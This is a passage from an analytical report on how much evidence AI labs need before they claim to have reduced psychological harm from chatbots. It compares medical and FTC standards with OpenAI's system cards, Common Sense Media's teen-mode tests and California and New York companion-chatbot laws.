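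The FDA is already trying a version of the trade in a pilot called TEMPO. The FDA says manufacturers can ask it not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before release, while they collect and share data from real use. By August 21, 2026, four companies had joined, two of them with mental health products (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*). SonderMind is making an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people.

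The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot, so joining the pilot does not show that a product works. According to MedTech Dive, people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use SonderMind's app, so even excellent results would be weak evidence about the users labs worry about most. Medicare will also reward providers when patients improve. If it compares patients only with their own starting scores, it will partly be paying for natural recovery and regression to the mean.

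### Germany, the United Kingdom and the Federal Trade Commission

In Germany, statutory health insurers pay for a prescribed app once the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices adds it to a directory. The app must already qualify as a medical device, and its maker must show that it has a positive effect on care. This can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in how patients cope with their illness and treatment. The maker has to compare people who use the app with people who don't, but the comparison group may receive no treatment, which is a weaker comparison than the FDA's advisers wanted.

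A maker with promising early data can get a provisional listing for a year, which the institute may extend by up to another year. To get the listing, the maker must submit a plan for a full evaluation, and an independent scientific institution must prepare that plan. If the maker can't prove a benefit in time, the institute removes the app. Since 2024, makers of apps in a higher risk class have had to prove a medical benefit from the start. A lab could similarly call a mitigation claim provisional, name the study that will test it and promise to withdraw the claim if the study doesn't support it.

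In the United Kingdom, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence standards framework that helps the health service decide which digital products are worth buying. The framework is not a law. NICE expects more evidence for products that treat or diagnose people than for those that only provide information. For treatments, it looks for studies showing better outcomes than current UK care, evidence that the benefit appears in ordinary use, and an agreed plan to track performance over time. It also asks for safeguarding assurances when a product's users are vulnerable, even if the product isn't a treatment.

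The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, is the most relevant of these bodies for mitigation claims. Its rules cover what a company tells consumers, whether or not the product is a medical device. According to the FTC's 2022 guidance on health products, which covers apps, a company needs "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health benefits and safety. Experts in the field must have conducted and evaluated the research objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. Claims about health benefits usually need randomized, controlled trials in people. The company must have the evidence before it makes the claim, and it is responsible for what its advertising implies as well as what it states.

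The FTC applied this standard to Lumosity, a set of games that Lumos Labs advertised as brain training. The company said the games could improve performance at work and school and delay memory loss and dementia. In 2016 it agreed to pay $2 million to settle the FTC's charges that it lacked the science to support these claims. The settlement also required it to have human clinical testing before making similar claims.

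People who play Lumosity's games for weeks usually get better at them, but the FTC did not accept this as proof that the games helped them in the rest of their lives. The dispute about chatbots is similarly about whether better replies lead to less harm. But Lumosity was selling a benefit, and it is less certain how the FTC or a court would treat a company that says it has made its own product less harmful. The lawsuit in which eight states accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults may provide part of the answer.

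### Whether a lab should meet a medical standard

One can argue as follows that a lab should have the evidence a medical regulator would expect before it says that it has mitigated a psychological harm:

1. The lab is making a claim about people's health.
2. Vulnerable people rely on that claim.
3. If the claim is wrong, the error affects a great many people at once.

Whether a lab is making a health claim depends on its wording. Altman's claim about mental health issues was about health. The percentages OpenAI published afterwards were about text, and good response-level tests can support a claim of that kind. Labs can therefore need less evidence by claiming less, but technically narrow wording isn't enough. If a lab publishes a 65% reduction beside figures on how many users are suicidal, many readers will conclude that fewer users are coming to harm, and the FTC would consider that impression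 too.

Vulnerable people are well known to rely on chatbots. If 0.15% of a billion weekly users still show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1.5 million people a week. There is much less evidence that they rely on labs' safety announcements. Most have probably never read a lab's safety report, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to look for one. Parents deciding whether to let a child use the product, clinicians advising patients, and lawmakers are more likely to rely on such claims. The lab relies on them too. When Altman cited OpenAI's progress as a reason to relax restrictions, the decision affected users who had never heard of the claim.

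A lab's errors can harm far more people than a therapist's, because a lab can change the replies that everyone receives on the same day. If an update raised the risk of serious harm by 1 in 1,000 among 1.5 million vulnerable people, it would harm 1,500 of them. The same increase among a therapist's 50 patients would most likely harm nobody. But the benefits of a good update scale in the same way. Scale is therefore a reason to find out whether an update helps or harms, but it does not by itself show that medicine has the best methods for doing so. Car makers also sell to millions of people, and regulators rely heavily on crash tests with dummies, whose results they can compare with injuries on real roads. Simulated users could play a similar role for chatbots if researchers had compared the simulated results with harms to real users.

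Even if all three premises are true, the phrase "a medical standard" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that a lab needs official permission before it releases an update, or that a lab should follow the methods of medical research before it makes a claim about health. The lab would then have to choose the endpoint in advance, use a fair comparator, record adverse events and let outsiders check the results. The argument supports the second meaning much better than the first. For rare harms, it also supports studies much larger than Rejoyn's.

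### The product is not a treatment

Labs can reply that medical standards are for products people use as medicine. A lab makes no medical promise about a chatbot that helps with homework and recipes, and nobody expects a search engine or a novel to go through a clinical trial because some readers are depressed. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI made a related argument to the FDA's committee, saying that AI wellness products could remain low-risk under the existing rules and that the FDA should not burden them with overly prescriptive new ones.

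Zuckerman objected that the line between wellness and medicine is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many young people already use them for mental health support. Both objections are about how people use a product, but its classification under US law depends mainly on what the maker intends. Under current law, the labs' reply is a good reason not to require FDA authorization for every general-purpose chatbot.

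Safety claims about a chatbot need strong evidence even if the chatbot is not a medical treatment. A toy is not a treatment either, but a company that says its toy is safe for toddlers should be able to prove it. The FTC's standard rests on the same idea. Strict rules for claims could encourage labs to say nothing about psychological harm, since they would then need no evidence. Laws that require labs to disclose safety information could reduce that incentive. Medical authorization could weaken accountability. Abrams warned that once the FDA has authorized an autonomous product, its maker may cite the authorization to defend itself against people it has harmed.

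### Removing a hazard is not claiming a benefit

A lab doesn't need a trial to announce that it has removed replies that encourage suicide, just as a paint manufacturer doesn't need one to announce that it has removed lead. The lab is claiming to have removed a danger, not to improve anyone's health, and it would be perverse to demand more evidence for a fix than for the original product.

To claim that it has mitigated a harm, a lab needs evidence like that for replacing lead paint. Scientists have established that lead harms children, chemists can measure whether the new paint contains any, and the manufacturer can check that the replacement isn't toxic too. A lab can come close to meeting these conditions for replies that encourage suicide, if it can show that they have become rarer and that nothing equally bad has taken their place. Adding a safeguard of doubtful benefit, such as break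 reminders, doesn't meet them, because nobody has shown that going without it was a hazard.

The reply therefore justifies a specific claim, such as "our chatbot encourages suicide in fewer of our test conversations than it did in June", but not the claim that suicides linked to the chatbot have fallen. The second claim is about a benefit, even though the lab caused the original problem.

### Delay has victims

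Demanding better evidence can harm people if it delays a safer product. In the earlier example, a lab's update cuts serious harm from 200 people a week to 120. If the lab waited for a six-month trial before releasing it, about 2,080 more people would be seriously harmed. The same concern applies to AI therapy, since many people with depression get no treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, told the committee not to expect perfection from these systems, and compared them to self-driving cars, which are judged against human drivers.

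A lab can avoid the harms of delay by releasing an update before it claims that the update works, because releasing it requires less certainty than making the claim. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 90% chance that an update will prevent 80 serious cases a week and a 10% chance that it will cause 80. Releasing it prevents an expected 64 cases a week (0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 80), so the lab has good reason to go ahead unless a short trial could quickly settle the question. But if it also told the public that harm had fallen, there would be a 10% chance that harm had actually risen. It could instead say that it expects the update to help and is measuring whether it does.

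Waiting to make the claim could still do some harm. A worried parent might keep a teenager away from a chatbot that had become safer and would have helped. That harm is probably small compared with the risk of falsely reassuring parents, particularly if the lab describes the update honestly in the meantime. When a lab wants to use its claim to loosen restrictions, as Altman did, waiting instead keeps the existing protections in place until the evidence arrives, and the people who lose out are mainly adults who would have preferred a less cautious chatbot.

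## What labs publish, set against these standards

In October 2025, OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer substandard replies. It has since added harder tests, more simulated users and separate results for teenagers, but these still measure only the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's 28-day trial with MIT measured outcomes in users, but it compared different ways of using ChatGPT, not versions with and without a safeguard.

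### OpenAI's latest system cards

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published at least four system cards, its reports on how it tests models for safety: *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* on October 26, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17.

For the Astra card, OpenAI again tested the model on conversations chosen for their difficulty and measured the share of replies and actions that didn't break company policy. OpenAI switched off the product's other safeguards to test the model alone, and found that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

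OpenAI also tested conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. It ran the tests with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations, and reports significant gains for Astra on every set. In tests of how the models treat users under 18, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance.

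The card also has a section on simulated users in mental health conversations, and the two October cards add results from MentalHealthBench, an open set of tests that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The tests cover everyday difficulties as well as emergencies.

These results show progress from one model to the next, but they can't be combined to measure progress over time. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with newer scores, because its policies, graders and test conversations change. If one model passes 90% of a test and its successor passes 85% of a harder one, those scores don't show which model is safer. MentalHealthBench could help because outsiders can run the same conversations on old and new models, if OpenAI keeps the old models available and doesn't train new ones on the test.

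OpenAI uses better methods elsewhere in the Astra card. When it tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, it published 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker program that was not used in training, so OpenAI could check whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. It could test mental health replies the same way, using conversations written by clinicians who did not help train the model or write OpenAI's standard.

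Outside evaluators would help too. The OpenAI card includes evaluations of Astra's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but its table of contents lists no outside evaluation under health. Nineteen days after publishing the card, on September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, its general health test, because it had set up the test incorrectly. An outside group repeating the test might have found the mistake sooner.

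### Risk that builds up over time

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about warning signs in one conversation that ChatGPT can use in a later one. A specially trained model writes them. Without such notes, a chatbot that considers each conversation separately could miss the danger when a user hints on Monday that life isn't worth living and on Thursday asks a question that would seem innocent from anyone else. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

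OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation. It reports that safe responses "improved by 50%" in tests with long conversations about suicide and self-harm. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI published neither the number of test conversations nor the underlying rates, so the 50% could be a small or a large rise in the share of safe responses.

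| Possible meaning of "improved by 50%" | Safe replies before | Safe replies after | Fall in unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many again, from a low start | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| Half as many again, from a higher start | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| 50 percentage points | 45% | 95% | 91% |

Before the update, ChatGPT failed at least a third of OpenAI's tests with long conversations. Its pass rate rose by half and can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at two-thirds or less. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it started at 50% or less. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT failed at least 28% of the tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI had designed the tests to be hard, so failure rates in ordinary use were probably much lower.

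OpenAI also had the safety summaries rated more than 4,000 times. They scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that most summaries contained small errors or, if the scale runs from 1 to 5, that 83.5% were perfect and 16.5% got the lowest possible score. A badly wrong summary might lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal who isn't, or to overlook someone who is. OpenAI should therefore publish the share of summaries with serious errors.

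Safety summaries are easier to study in users than most safeguards because they are separate from the main model. OpenAI could randomly assign users to have their summaries kept for a shorter or longer time and compare the users' outcomes. Everyone would have the safeguard, and the experiment could continue when the model changed. The work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, although delusions and dependence can also build up over many conversations.

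OpenAI gives even less evidence about trusted contacts, people a user in distress might want to reach. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) listed connecting users to them among four areas of work that September. In the May 2026 post, OpenAI described connecting people with someone they trust as part of ChatGPT's response to distress, but the post's results don't show how often a contact was reached or whether the user was better off.

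Helping someone reach a friend could backfire if users confide less for fear that someone will be told, or if the contact responds badly. OpenAI could test this by inviting a random half of users to name a contact (a randomized encouragement design). It would need to measure outcomes outside the chat, since a drop in alarming messages might only mean that people had stopped confiding.

### Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens

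On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families about technology, had just finished testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. Its Youth AI Safety Institute then repeated the tests with the new teen mode. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them sent before the launch. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

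Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual role-play, and it generally didn't facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. The institute's main concerns were whether ChatGPT directed teenagers to support and whether it alerted their parents.

#### Crisis referrals

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how often replies to those 201 prompts included each kind of help. The intervals are rough calculations from the institute's percentages, with the two rounds of testing treated as independent.

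| What the reply included | Before teen mode | After | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 (−19 to −1) |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% | −10 (−19 to −1) |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 (−19 to +1) |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% | −3 (−11 to +5) |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 (+1 to +13) |

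ChatGPT missed 26% of warranted referrals after the launch (the "more than one in four" in the institute's summary) and 23% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the kind of help changed, with fewer referrals to hotlines and more advice to talk to an adult. Whether teenagers are worse off as a result depends on which advice they follow, which this kind of test can't show.

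The changes also differed by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also stopped asking most of the questions it had used to check on a user's safety. The share of its replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards. Replies became shorter but harder to read, with the reading level on the full set of mental health prompts rising from about eighth grade to tenth grade.

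According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true. Suppose 1,000 teenagers need a hotline each week, and ChatGPT shows one to 330 of them and to 100 teenagers who don't need it. After an update, it shows one to 230 of those in need and 400 of the others. The total rises by 47%, from 430 to 630, while 100 fewer teenagers in need see a hotline.

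In one part of the institute's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of the prompts warranted one. OpenAI could settle whether ChatGPT refers teenagers appropriately by having clinicians review a random sample of their conversations, then publishing what share of the warranted referrals ChatGPT made and what share of its referrals were unneeded.

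#### Alerts to parents

If a parent and a teenager link their accounts, OpenAI can alert the parent when it detects a high-risk conversation. The institute created more than a dozen new linked accounts to test this. Testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on them for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived.

OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this to its help pages. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's view that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its interpretation.

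Only the accounts linked for longer than three hours matter. If there were six, for example, and none produced an alert, the 95% upper bound on the alert rate would be 39%. Even so few accounts would be good evidence that alerts usually fail in conversations like these. The institute should publish how long each account had been linked so that readers can do this calculation with the real number.

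In the rest of its testing, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, from an account on which testers ran 990 prompts over several weeks. They arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations and not on how serious any one conversation is. That is possible, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had been used for weeks, while those that produced none were new and free. The institute could separate these explanations by linking new accounts, leaving them unused for a few days and then running the same conversations.

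Parents may also have relied on alerts about eating disorders before they were available. OpenAI announced the alerts on August 18 but didn't make them available until September 10.

#### Age, attachment and breaks

Teenagers who register as adults get teen mode only if OpenAI's software detects their age. Over seven days, testers ran about 1,000 prompts on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, in which they talked about middle school and said they were 13. None of the accounts switched to teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but it did show that a 13-year-old can go at least a week without the full protections.

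The institute also found little change in how ChatGPT handles attachment. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both before and after the launch that they didn't have to stop. OpenAI, however, found an improvement in emotional reliance when it tested Astra with under-18 protections on. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI tested difficult conversations against its own policy, while the institute looked for friendly language in ordinary ones. Neither test measured whether teenagers became more attached.

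Testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. If the reminder depends on the length of each chat, a teenager who often starts new ones could spend all evening on ChatGPT without seeing it.

#### How much weight the tests deserve

The institute acknowledges that the model may have changed between its two rounds of testing, so teen mode might not have caused the differences. It could have checked by running the same prompts in both rounds on adult accounts, which didn't get teen mode, and comparing the changes in the two groups (a difference-in-differences comparison). The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed.

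ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses industry funding and says it has complete editorial independence. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no control over the findings. Funding from OpenAI would be more likely to make the institute lenient than harsh, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss the criticism.

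The tests are strong evidence that some safeguards did not work as a parent would expect. They don't show how often real teenagers come to harm, because adults wrote the messages. The institute credits OpenAI with publishing more about this launch than many companies do, but notes that it has not published the safety data on each feature that outsiders would need to check its promises.

### The staff who read distressing chats

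Some of the best information about failures comes from people who read real conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at OpenAI must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that a small team reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others, and could ban accounts or refer imminent threats to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

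A small team could not read every worrying conversation in time to help. If a reviewer can read 500 conversations a week, OpenAI would need 3,000 reviewers to read, in a week, one conversation from each of the roughly 1.5 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reviewing false alarms would take more.

Two reviewers could read a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations in a week to measure how well the chatbot responds. If they judged 10% of the replies to be bad, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8% to 12%, or wider if the reviewers disagreed with each other. OpenAI could repeat this after each update. It could also publish how long flagged conversations wait for review and what share nobody reads, so that outsiders could judge whether human review helps prevent harm or only records it afterward.

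### How the evidence compares across labs

Outside researchers have also tested other labs' chatbots. Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found the chatbots handled explicit suicide and self-harm content better than before, but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions that affect young people. For these labs, the table also draws on Transluce's evaluation and on *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users.

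The table groups this evidence by lab. "Unpublished" means the lab has not released the information with those results, though the lab may have collected it. The rows based on outside research don't show what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Character.AI measure or publish themselves.

| Lab and source of evidence | Endpoint | Comparator | Dropout | Follow-up | Rare harms | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
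| OpenAI, October 2025 update | Replies that meet its standard | August GPT-5 or GPT-4o | No users followed | None after the reply | Number of users harmed unpublished | Traffic data unpublished |
| OpenAI, May 2026 update | Safe replies when risk builds up | ChatGPT without the update | No users followed | None after the test conversations | Number of users harmed unpublished | Test conversations unpublished |
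| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | Replies that don't break its policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No users followed | None after the test conversations | Not measured by these tests | Outside evaluators for alignment, none listed under health |
| OpenAI, tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute | Referrals, alerts and friendly language | The same prompts before teen mode | No real teenagers followed | Up to several weeks per account | Not measured by these tests | Ordinary accounts |
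| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, tests by Transluce | Replies to simulated users in crisis | Older models | No users followed | About 20 messages | Not measured by these tests | Special access from Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Character.AI, *Living with AI Companions* | Well-being and time with people | People who chose to use it less | 63% | About 12 months | Too few people to detect them | Users recruited through a survey site |

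Only the Character.AI study followed users, and it did not randomly assign them. The tests of OpenAI's updates rightly use an earlier version of the chatbot for comparison, but they measure only the chatbot's replies. None of these studies randomly assigned users to two versions and measured their outcomes, so none of this evidence can establish that a lab's update reduced psychological harm.

### What the law makes labs disclose

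California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some products, such as customer service bots. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish its details on their websites.

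From July 1, 2027, the law as signed requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data.

The number of referrals doesn't measure what happens to users. Like OpenAI's hotline data, it could rise because the chatbot recognizes more people in danger, gives more unneeded referrals, has more users or causes more crises. The law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but the annual report doesn't have to include how many users had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or got better.

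New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. As enacted, the law doesn't require operators to report publicly on either safeguard.

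Both laws can force a company to have a safeguard, and California's will produce some data that outsiders can compare from year to year. A lab could comply with both and still not know whether its users are safer. The California reports would be more useful if operators added the number of users, the share of referrals that clinicians considered necessary, and an estimate of how many people in danger received no referral.

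### Reasons for publishing less

Labs could publish the number of test conversations, the failure rate before an update and a classifier's error rate without revealing anything about any individual. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations themselves when they involve suicide or delusions, since a person's story can identify them even after names are removed.

Labs can also give outsiders limited access without releasing chats. The anonymized patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce protected users' privacy, but they didn't let Transluce check OpenAI's traffic figures. To check such figures, approved clinicians could grade a random sample of conversations on the lab's computers and take away only the totals. OpenAI staff already read some users' chats, so a lab would have to explain why a few outsiders shouldn't do so under the same confidentiality rules. Users should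 know about the arrangement and be able to refuse.

A lab might also worry about litigation. If it published that its chatbot still fails in 8% of dangerous conversations, lawyers for an injured user could quote that number in court. Lawyers suing a competitor that never measured its failures would have no such number. That disadvantage could discourage labs from looking for harm at all.

Drug companies also face lawsuits over side effects, yet the FDA was able to combine 91 trials of GLP-1 drugs when it investigated a possible link to suicidal thoughts. A lab could similarly give its full results to a regulator or an independent panel, which would publish its judgement on whether they support the lab's claim. This wouldn't remove the legal risk, because a court might still order the lab to hand over the data. But that risk can't justify publishing only the favourable part of a result, so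 a lab whose lawyers won't let it release the failure rates behind a 50% improvement should not advertise the improvement.

Finally, labs can argue that their measures change too fast for long-term comparisons. Old tests become too easy for new models, and clinicians' views of a good reply change. Those are good reasons to introduce new tests, but a lab can also keep running an old one, as Transluce did with one set of tests for models released over more than two years. Because Transluce's transcripts and scoring rules are public, labs could train future models to do well on them. An outside group could prevent this by keeping a second set of conversations secret, running it on every major release and publishing the scores with confidence intervals.
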